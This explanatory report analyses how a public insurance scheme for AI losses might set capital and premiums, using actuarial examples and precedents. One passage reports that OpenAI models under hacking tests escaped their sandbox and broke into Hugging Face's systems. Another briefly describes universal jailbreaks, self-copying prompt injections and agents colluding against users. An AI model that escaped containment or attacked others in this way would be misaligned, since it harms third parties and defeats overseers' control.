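# Capital, Pricing and Loss Absorption in Government Insurance for AI Harms

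## Why government insurance for AI losses is proposed

Government insurance for AI harms is a proposed arrangement in which a state would pay part of the losses that artificial intelligence causes. The state could insure companies directly, sell cover to their insurers, or simply promise to pay. The term "public scheme" includes all three. Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

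Government insurance for AI losses has precedents. The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants on their own. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Gregory Allen recounts this history in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that the worst AI losses, like these losses, are too large and too closely linked for private insurers to carry alone. The paper was funded by Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private auditors for AI systems, and licensing such auditors is one of Allen's four recommendations.

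### How insurance works

A hypothetical town has 10,000 houses, each of which would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any year. Few owners could pay for a new house, so each pays an insurer a fixed yearly sum, the premium, and the insurer rebuilds whatever burns. An owner's demand for payment is a claim. On average, ten houses burn a year and claims come to $3 million, or $300 per house. The premium would be somewhat higher than that, to cover staff, offices and a return for whoever puts money at risk.

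Ten fires a year is only an average. Occasionally twenty houses burn, and the insurer owes $6 million but has collected only about $3 million to pay claims. It therefore holds capital, which is money, or a firm pledge of money, to cover losses above the expected amount. With $3 million of capital, the insurer can pay for twenty fires. If fires start independently, more than twenty houses burn in only about one year in 600.

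All of this assumes that the fires are independent. Suppose a wildfire takes 2,000 houses. The claims come to $600 million, or two hundred years of premiums, and the insurer goes bankrupt with most of its customers unpaid. To guard against this, it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It might keep the first $6 million of a year's losses (its retention) and pay a reinsurer to cover the next band, or layer, from $6 million to $60 million. The reinsurer can afford this because it covers hundreds of towns, and they rarely burn together. A government may then promise to pay any losses above $60 million, which is called a backstop. In the wildfire year, taxpayers would pay $540 million, the reinsurer $54 million and the insurer $6 million.

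An indemnity is a simpler promise than insurance. Suppose an electrician's bad wiring causes fires and the building owners sue. If the town council agrees to pay whatever the courts order the electrician to pay, it has indemnified the electrician. The promise binds even if the council collects no premium and holds no capital. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google already indemnify business customers against intellectual-property claims. The electrician could have bought liability insurance instead, which pays people the policyholder has harmed. Most of the dispute over AI cover is about this kind of insurance.

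### What AI companies can buy

Insurance written specifically for AI exists, but only in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Jean Eaglesham that Hindustan Times ran as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla, a specialist with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million. Policy wording can narrow the cover further. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that pay only when a model named in advance was doing its declared job. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain, and large language models are hard to explain.

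The biggest developers have somewhat more coverage. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the policy, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement came to $1.5 billion, five times that sum and thirty times the largest specialist limit. CSIS reports that Anthropic paid the settlement from its own balance sheet, while *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not pay all of it. On either account, an ordinary lawsuit involving no catastrophe exceeded the company's insurance.

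George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Eaglesham that the largest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Insurers specialising in AI estimate the developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These estimates should be treated with caution because the insurers have an incentive to overstate the need for their product.

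Anthropic, which does not sell insurance, made much the same point in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to a passage quoted in the National Law Review, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident. A prospectus is also biased toward listing risks, since a warning does the company little harm. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has also said the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

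AI developers could cover their own losses only up to a point. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the company's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay the copyright settlement more than eighty times. It also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the cash is hardly a reserve for victims. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked at captives, which are subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself, but a captive pays claims with its owner's money. Businesses that build on the models are worse placed to cover losses. Apart from the intellectual-property indemnity, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous twelve months of fees.

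Insurers have reasons to limit their cover for AI losses. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so there is no typical claim on which to base a premium. One faulty model could also produce claims on thousands of policies at once, which is known as accumulation risk. *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the insurance economist Martin Eling considers operational errors manageable if their cause is clear and the loss limited. Failures that hit many organisations together, losses with no clear culprit and extreme scenarios with little history are much harder to insure, and people propose a public scheme to cover them.

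### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that neither promise to pay for AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers have mostly provided this cover without charging for it or knowing which policyholders use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes it as unpriced, invisible and potentially destabilising.

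Insurers are gaining ways to exclude AI losses from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for much of the US market, published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. The broadest removes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Insurance Journal (2026) describes narrower versions that remove only advertising and personal injury, or only physical harm caused by a finished product or completed job. Some insurers write their own exclusions, such as W.R. Berkley, whose wording bars any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

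More than 60 insurance groups have filed such exclusions with state regulators. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports the fullest count, which comes from Trades Coverage, a company that itself sells insurance. Trades Coverage found no filings in mid-2025 and 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, covering the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The totals overstate the number of separate decisions because one insurer filing across the country generates dozens of records.

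In their filings, insurers are also adding AI exclusions first to the policies that would bear the largest losses. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), published by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reports figures from the data firm Insuraviews for January to April. Insurers attached about 40% of their generative-AI exclusions to umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after an ordinary policy has run out.

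Regulators have rarely refused the exclusions, but the share they have approved is less certain. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in April 2026 that states had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most. Insuraviews found that just over 41% had been approved and under 1% refused. The two approval rates cover different sets of filings, and the lower one probably includes many filings on which regulators had not yet ruled, since more than half were neither approved nor refused.

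An approved exclusion reduces cover only once an insurer uses it. Insurers often file forms to keep in reserve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned that it will recommend clients avoid insurers that impose AI exclusions (Marsh makes its money by placing such policies). However, McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to start using the forms soon, and the Insurance Services Office is already considering another set for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. At the end of 2026, the gap in cover already exists for frontier developers but is still largely a threat for ordinary businesses.

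AI agents have also caused a loss that no insurance policy clearly covers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models in a sealed environment when the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI under which it could claim. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote the CSIS paper.

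### Who wants a public scheme, and who does not

Some insurance officials have asked the US government for a backstop, which would relieve their industry of the losses it least wants. Allen, at CSIS, wants Congress to prepare one now but introduce it only once better incident data exists. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they cooperate on shared infrastructure such as incident data and standards. Otherwise, they warn, the market will stall. They list government backstops as a possible remedy for extreme risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain if the state covered the worst losses; the co-authors include staff of Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. Another AIUC author, Dattani (2026), in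 *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers themselves. Others want the state to require insurance without providing it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants mandatory liability cover modelled on the nuclear industry's, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends mandatory cover for certain applications. The clearest dissent comes from Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, who wrote in May 2026 that fears about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as the one for cyberattacks did. Critics of a backstop add that cheap public cover can weaken companies' incentive to be careful.

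Recent evidence supports Abraham and Sharkey. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will start selling a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized US firms on 1 January 2027. But a growing market for insuring small firms against misdirected payments and leaked data is weak evidence about whether anyone will insure a developer for $50 billion. The cyber insurance market also took about twenty years to mature.

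### What governments have done so far

No government runs a public scheme dedicated to AI losses. The terrorism programmes in the United States and Britain come closest, though they were not designed for the purpose. The American programme applies to a cyberattack if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, and Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018. An attack that used AI could presumably trigger either programme, but harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice could not.

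China has gone further towards a dedicated arrangement. On 2 March 2026 four bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on what Beijing calls "sci-tech insurance." According to CSIS, the guidelines call for a coordinated national risk-reserve system, which would set aside money to support specialised insurance in priority industries. These include AI, integrated circuits, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Trials will begin in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. PICC, a state-controlled company and the country's largest property insurer, already sells cover for copyright, portrait and reputational claims over AI-generated content.

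The aim is to speed up the adoption of technology, and the guidelines are a plan rather than a working fund. Allen's account does not give the reserve's size, its contributors or its payout rule, and without those details nobody can tell whether it would survive a large loss.

The fire insurer knew from its own records that $3 million of capital would be enough in all but one year in 600, and that insuring a house cost at least $300. It had also settled in advance who would pay for losses above $60 million. Nobody has comparable records for AI, but a government that wants to insure AI losses must still decide how much capital to hold, what price to charge, and who pays when the money runs out.

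## How AI losses can arrive together, and how large they can be

AI losses can share a cause, as the losses in a wildfire do, because thousands of companies run the same few models on the same few cloud services. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of policy. Trout and colleagues list six sources of accumulation in more technical detail.

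### How one cause produces many claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one company's model could affect a large share of the market at once. In a mild case in 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later.

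Companies depend on a single provider less than the 80% figure suggests. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a rival provider's model as a backup. The backup helps in an outage, but much less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

A model can also cause many claims without being faulty. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals obtained a model like that, insurers could face claims from hacked companies that had never used AI.

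Shared suppliers of cloud computing and software create a similar problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. A vulnerability that researchers found in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building AI agents, affected every agent built with it and could have leaked customer records. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, also lists poisoned data sources and shared code as risks. As AI writes more of the world's software, more companies will use the same code libraries, and a flaw in one library will expose every company that uses it. The faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 did not involve AI, but it shows how large losses from a shared supplier can be. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in US losses.

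Because copies of a model are identical, an attacker's trick that works on one copy works on the others, whereas a fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next. Some of these tricks, known as jailbreaks, get a model to ignore its safety rules, and researchers have found "universal" ones that work on models from several companies. They have also demonstrated prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) that copy themselves from one agent to another. So far these are laboratory demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also replace AI systems quickly, so hidden damage from a flaw has less time to build up than it did with asbestos.

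Failures that spread between agents are the least understood. Two agents can misread each other, work against each other or collude against their users, and each agent's reaction can set off the next, as when trading algorithms cause a flash crash. In early 2023 users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. In an experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents each correctly recognised a scam, but they agreed with each other instead of checking independently and became overconfident. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. No such failure has yet lasted long or caused a catastrophe.

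Court decisions could also make AI losses arrive together, without any technical failure. A single appeal ruling that widened developers' or users' liability would raise expected claims on every AI policy at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Insurers would also struggle to see these links in advance. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's model Claude, but not what it uses it for. One failure could lead to claims under cyber, professional liability and directors' policies, so an insurer that adds up its exposure separately for each type of policy would underestimate its possible loss from that failure.

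### What a shared cause does to an insurer

In example A, an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with $10 million of cover for AI losses. Each customer has a 1% chance a year of claiming, and every claim is for the full amount. The insurer therefore expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million.

If the claims are independent, the total is rarely far from $100 million and exceeds $190 million in fewer than one year in 200. Actuaries call $190 million the 99.5% loss quantile, the smallest loss that a year has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding.

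Now suppose that half the expected loss comes from a shared failure. Each year there is a 1% chance that a widely used model fails and 500 of the firms claim. Each firm also has a 0.5% chance of an independent claim. The expected loss is still $100 million, with $50 million from independent claims and $50 million from the shared failure (1% of $5 billion). But the 99.5% quantile rises from $190 million to about $5 billion, because the shared failure happens more than once every 200 years on average.

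The insurer could learn little about this risk from its own records. In 99 years out of 100, the failure does not happen and claims average only $50 million. The insurer has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without a failure. It would look very profitable over those years, but if it used them to set premiums, it would charge half of what it should.

Selling more policies does not solve the problem. If customers' losses were independent, growing from 1,000 customers to 10,000 would reduce the quantile from 1.9 times the expected loss to about 1.3 times, which is the usual reason for insurers to grow. With the shared failure, the quantile would stay at about fifty times the expected loss however many firms joined.

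It helps if customers rely on different providers. Suppose the 500 exposed firms used five providers, with 100 firms on each, and each provider had an independent 1% chance of failure. The expected loss would not change, but the quantile would fall from $5 billion to about $1.1 billion. This works only if the providers fail independently. A universal jailbreak that hit all five at once would still cause the full $5 billion loss.

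According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He said they cannot afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The risk of so many losses from one mistake is one reason insurers keep limits low and exclude AI from ordinary policies.

### The Berliner criteria

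Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern whether an insurer can predict and bear the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. Two more are whether buyers can afford an adequate premium and whether the insurer can offer acceptable limits. The last two are whether the cover is legal and whether it is consistent with public policy.

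The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the checklist to generative AI. According to CSIS, it found that generative AI fails three criteria, poses some problems on five and few on one.

It failed on the maximum possible loss. The Geneva Association gives the example of faulty or malicious AI-written code that disrupts services on a massive scale. Errors in health care or finance could also be very costly if they persisted for a long time. A limit on each policy is not enough to contain such losses, because in Example A a limit of $10 million per firm still adds up to $5 billion.

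It also failed on the average loss, because AI has no typical claim. CSIS lists a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million claim against Google, which fall between the extremes of Air Canada's chatbot refund and Anthropic's copyright settlement. The list is loose, since criminals used deepfakes to steal Arup's money and Google's case concerns defamation. Sorting the cases more carefully would leave even fewer of each kind for calculating an average.

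The third failure is information asymmetry, as insurers mostly don't know how their customers use AI. A company may take less care once it has cover (moral hazard), and the companies with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy (adverse selection). The Geneva Association surveyed business insurance customers and found higher demand among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, which is consistent with adverse selection. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded that most of their answers rested on opinion because insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI".

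The other criteria are less of an obstacle. Data on AI losses is scarce now, but the Geneva Association expects the losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. It also worries that small firms will find the premiums too high, that insurers will hesitate to offer high limits, and that copyright and liability law will keep changing.

The Geneva Association acknowledges that these verdicts are a matter of judgement. They cover generative AI as a whole, so a shop's chatbot and a frontier developer are rated the same. Not all three failures strengthen the case for a public scheme. A government can absorb a larger maximum loss than any insurer because it can borrow far more, but it has no obvious advantage in knowing how a hospital uses its chatbot. It may know more about the most dangerous models, and Trout and colleagues suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from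 its classified tests.

### How large a catastrophe could be

In example A, the insurer can calculate the worst loss from the number of policies it has sold and the limit on each. A frontier developer sued by the victims of a disaster has no such ceiling on its losses, so example B treats the size of the loss as uncertain. Each year there is a 1% chance of one catastrophe and no chance of more than one. Every catastrophe costs at least $5 billion, and the probability that it costs more than *x* billion dollars is (5/*x*)^*a*.

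The exponent *a* is the tail index, which describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If *a* is 2, doubling the size of the loss divides the probability by four, so a quarter of catastrophes cost more than $10 billion and a sixteenth cost more than $20 billion. If *a* is 1, doubling the loss only halves the probability, and a quarter of catastrophes cost more than $20 billion. A lower tail index means more of the danger lies in extreme events.

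The average size of a catastrophe, in billions of dollars, is 5*a*/(*a* − 1) when *a* is greater than 1. This gives $10 billion at *a* = 2 and $30 billion at *a* = 1.2. At *a* = 1 the average is infinite, because catastrophes between $5 billion and $10 billion add about $3.5 billion to it, those between $10 billion and $20 billion add the same amount, and so does every further doubling. Real losses cannot be infinite, so the average at *a* = 1 depends entirely on the largest loss included in the calculation.

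An insurance scheme can limit the losses it covers by capping its payouts. With a cap of $100 billion per catastrophe, the average payout is 5 + 5(1 − 20^(1−*a*))/(*a* − 1) billion dollars, which approaches 5 + 5 ln 20 (about 20) as *a* approaches 1.

| Tail index *a* | Average size | Average payout, capped at $100 billion | Catastrophes above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 billion | $9.8 billion | 1 in 400 |
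| 1.2 | $30 billion | $16.3 billion | 1 in 36 |
| 1 | infinite | $20.0 billion | 1 in 20 |

The cap makes almost no difference at *a* = 2, but at *a* = 1.2 it removes nearly half of the average loss. Victims, the developer or taxpayers paying after the event still bear that half.

### Why data cannot settle the tail index

A government considering such a scheme could learn little about *a* from past losses, even with a long record. Suppose it had records of ten catastrophes, which would take about a thousand years to collect with a 1% chance of one each year. The chance that none of the ten had cost more than $100 billion would be 98% if *a* were 2, 76% if *a* were 1.2, and 60% if *a* were 1. A record with no loss above $100 billion is therefore consistent with all three values.

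Using the size of every loss, instead of only looking for very large ones, gives a better estimate of *a*, with a standard error of roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of catastrophes. Even so, telling an *a* of 1.2 from 1 with reasonable confidence would take well over a hundred catastrophes, or more than ten thousand years of data. No existing record of AI losses comes close to that.

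Smaller AI incidents, such as a wrongly promised refund, are much more common, but they are a poor guide to the likely cost of a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Martin Eling examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found that reported cases were growing by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, according to Homeland Security News Wire. He warns that these rates also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting and database coverage, so insurers should not treat them as estimates of losses. Even a perfect count of small incidents would help only if large disasters followed the same pattern.

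The pattern may also be changing. Trout and colleagues estimate that the number of incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period the largest losses grew, from invented refund policies to wrongful-death lawsuits. An insurer that tracked only the incident rate could conclude that AI was becoming safer to insure while the tail index was getting worse. Claims records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so last year's losses come from systems that companies have largely replaced.

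### Published estimates of catastrophe size

Without usable records, researchers estimate catastrophe sizes by imagining an event and working out its consequences. In the most prominent estimate for AI, Trout and colleagues say that a disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. Most of that loss, they say, would come afterwards, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted and investors pulled their money out.

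They based this figure on University of Cambridge studies of cyberattacks, including a 2015 scenario with Lloyd's of an attack on the US power grid, and on what happened after September 11, rather than on a model of an AI disaster. The September 11 comparison supports their account of how the damage would spread better than it supports their estimate of its size. By their own figures, the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion in lost lives and property. The total was less than three times the direct damage, whereas several trillion dollars from $100 billion in direct damage would be thirty times or more.

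A multiple that large is possible. A loss of $3 trillion is only about 2% of five years of US output. Investment in AI has also become a main source of US growth, so a collapse of confidence in AI could do more harm than the collapse of confidence in air travel did in 2001. But much of that loss would come from the economy's dependence on AI investment, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that disappointing profits could set off the same collapse without any accident.

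The cyber scenarios behind such figures are more systematic but still hypothetical. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that an attack on a major payment system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. They modelled three levels of severity across 107 countries and took a weighted average. The results ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The extreme case must have received less than a tenth of the weight, because the average is so close to the bottom of that range. A modeller who thought the extreme case more likely would have reported a much larger average from the same calculations. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, Lloyd's acknowledges that attacks of this kind "have never been seen".

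In some of the worst AI scenarios, terrorists use a model to help make a biological weapon, and the closest comparison is a pandemic. Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a hypothetical pandemic would cost $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. At the top of the range, the world would lose 6.4% of its output. No insurer and few governments could pay for losses of that size.

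Most of these trillions would never become insurance claims. A restaurant that loses customers in a recession usually has nobody to sue, so no liability policy would pay for its losses. The $100 billion of direct damage is therefore a better guide to what a public scheme might have to pay than the trillions in lost output. Even that figure may be too high for a scheme that covers only legal liabilities, since some victims could not prove who caused their losses.

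Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. In example B, a state that stepped in only above $50 billion would pay in 1% of catastrophes if *a* is 2, about 6% if *a* is 1.2, and 10% if *a* is 1, and nobody can measure *a*.

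## How much capital a scheme needs, and in what form

A government insuring AI catastrophes would have to choose how much capital to hold without knowing the tail index. Insurance supervisors usually set capital requirements by defining a very bad year and requiring insurers to hold enough money to survive it. Example B, with a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe costing at least $5 billion, shows how much the required capital depends on the tail index.

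### Defining a very bad year

One definition is the loss quantile, which example A used. If *L* is the loss in a year and *p* is the level of confidence, such as 99.5%, the quantile is

*q*(*p*) = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* > *x*) ≤ 1 − *p*

Under Solvency II, which has applied in the European Union since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of still covering its obligations a year later. An insurer that just meets this standard would fail about once in 200 years. The calculation includes new disasters, falling investments, and old claims that cost more than expected. A year is a short horizon, but an insurer that survives it can usually raise new capital or transfer its policies to a competitor. A public scheme for AI losses could not count on transferring its policies, because it would exist to cover losses that private insurers did not want.

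In example B, the chance that a year's loss exceeds *x* billion dollars is 0.01 × (5/*x*)^*a*. Solving for the loss gives, in billions of dollars,

*q*(*p*) = 5 × (0.01/(1 − *p*))^(1/*a*)

The fraction in the bracket is 2 at 99.5% and 10 at 99.9%.

The quantile ignores how bad the years beyond it are. Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the loss across the worst years, such as the worst 0.5%. For a scheme that caps its payouts at *C*,

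ES(*p*) = *q* + (1/(1 − *p*)) × ∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *q* to *C*

In example B this equals *q* + *q*(1 − (*q*/*C*)^(*a*−1))/(*a* − 1), or *q* + *q* ln(*C*/*q*) when *a* is 1.

| Tail index *a* | Quantile at 99.5% | Quantile at 99.9% | Expected shortfall at 99.5%, payouts capped at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7.1 billion | $15.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 1.2 | $8.9 billion | $34.1 billion | $26.0 billion |
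| 1 | $10.0 billion | $50.0 billion | $33.0 billion |

At the European standard, the tail index seems to matter little, because the capital required stays between $7.1 billion and $10 billion. But a scheme with that much capital would run out of money in half of the catastrophes it exists to pay for, because catastrophes happen once in 100 years and the 1-in-200-year loss is therefore the median catastrophe.

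To pay in full for nine catastrophes out of ten, the scheme needs capital equal to the 99.9% quantile. This requirement more than triples, from $15.8 billion to $50 billion, as *a* falls from 2 to 1. Expected shortfall more than doubles over the same range, even with the cap. Without the cap, it would be $14 billion at *a* = 2, $53 billion at *a* = 1.2 and infinite at *a* = 1.

A government could not learn from any loss record which row of the table applies. Suppose it assumed that *a* was 2 and so held $15.8 billion, expecting the money to run out once in 1,000 years. If *a* were actually 1, the money would run out about once in 316 years, and the government would probably go a century without noticing its mistake.

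The 1% chance of a catastrophe is also an assumption, and the quantile is very sensitive to it. If the true chance were 0.4%, more than 99.5% of years would pass without a loss, so the 99.5% quantile would be zero and a regulator applying the European rule would require no capital. Expected shortfall would still be $7.8 billion to $16 billion, which makes it the better measure for a scheme that covers only rare disasters. Switzerland's insurance supervisor uses expected shortfall at the 99% level. In example B, expected shortfall at that level equals the average capped payout for a catastrophe.

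Premiums could not supply this capital quickly. The scheme's expected payout is only $98 million to $200 million a year, depending on *a*. If it charged that much in premiums and earned no interest, it would need 50 to 70 years to save up the 99.5% quantile, and there is a 40% to 50% chance of a catastrophe before then. Somebody therefore has to provide or promise the capital at the start.

### A fixed percentage for mortgages

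The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US agency, insures lenders against home buyers who stop paying. Its fund covers more than 8.4 million ordinary mortgages with over $1.7 trillion outstanding, according to EconoTimes' *Mortgage Groups Press FHA To Cut Insurance Premiums As Fund Stays Strong*. Congress requires the fund to keep capital of at least 2% of the mortgages it insures, and an independent actuary reviews its finances every year.

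*FHA Single-Family Mortgage Insurance* (Jones 2022) defines the fund's capital as its present assets plus the present value of the net cash it expects from existing mortgages. *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025*, the annual report to Congress by the housing department (HUD), shows that the fund had $139.7 billion in hand and expected $66.7 billion of revenue and $17.5 billion of losses. Its capital was therefore $188.9 billion, or 11.47% of the insured mortgages. By September 2026 the ratio had fallen to 10.29%.

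The 2% minimum has already failed once. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, judged that 2% appeared sufficient for moderately severe downturns (GAO 2002). House prices then fell by almost 27% between 2007 and 2011. Lenders eventually claimed on 26.8% of the mortgages that the FHA insured in 2007, compared with an average of 11.5% for mortgages insured from 1975 to 2010. The capital ratio dropped below 2% in 2009, reached −0.11% in 2013 and stayed below 2% until 2015.

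In 2013 the fund also took money from the Treasury for the first time. Each year the government re-estimates what existing mortgages will cost, and if the cost has risen, the FHA must move money from a secondary reserve account to its primary one. That year the secondary account was $1.7 billion short. The FHA has standing authority to draw on the Treasury for such shortfalls, so Congress did not have to vote. The money was for losses the FHA expected in the future, and no lender had gone unpaid.

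GAO's *Federal Housing Administration* (2017) criticised the 2% rule because Congress had not tied it to a scenario that the fund should survive, or specified what the FHA must do if the fund's capital ratio fell below the minimum. GAO asked Congress to name the economic conditions that the fund should withstand without extra money. A public scheme for AI would need to set out both the scenario and the response to a shortfall in its founding law, since nobody can tell whether a capital target is too low without knowing what it is meant to withstand.

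The FHA's loss estimates vary widely, even though it has millions of mortgages and decades of records to draw on. It put expected losses at $47.0 billion in 2019, $10.1 billion in 2022 and $23.9 billion in 2023, although the value of insured mortgages changed by less than a tenth. Rowland's *Federally backed loans cover two in five first-time mortgages* reports that in the first half of fiscal 2026 the FHA lost 34.19% of what it paid out on claims, against a predicted 24.41%. The fund can currently absorb such errors. Under the harshest stress test in the 2025 report, its capital ratio stayed at 4.42%, more than twice the minimum.

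A large surplus creates a different problem, which is pressure to spend it. When the ratio reached 3.20% in 1999, politicians proposed using the money or reducing the income that produced it. In November 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association cited the fund's strength as a reason to cut premiums. The AI scheme in example B would have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe, and in each of those years its reserve would look larger than necessary.

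A flat percentage would also work badly for AI catastrophes. It works for mortgages because most borrowers keep paying even in a crash. For a scheme with a $100 billion limit, 2% is $2 billion, which is less than half the loss from the smallest catastrophe in example B.

### A calculated maximum for rocket launches

The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* makes licensed commercial space launch companies buy insurance, or show that they have the funds, to compensate for the "maximum probable loss". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates that amount for each licence. The amount is a quantile, so losses can exceed it. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) counts losses to government property if their probability is at least one in 100,000, and losses to the public if it is at least one in ten million. The statute never requires more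 than $500 million of liability cover.

The government can pay successful claims above the private cover, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation since 1989. Congress must provide the money, and the government will not pay for a licensee's wilful misconduct. Congress granted the arrangement for a limited term in 1988 and has had to extend it repeatedly.

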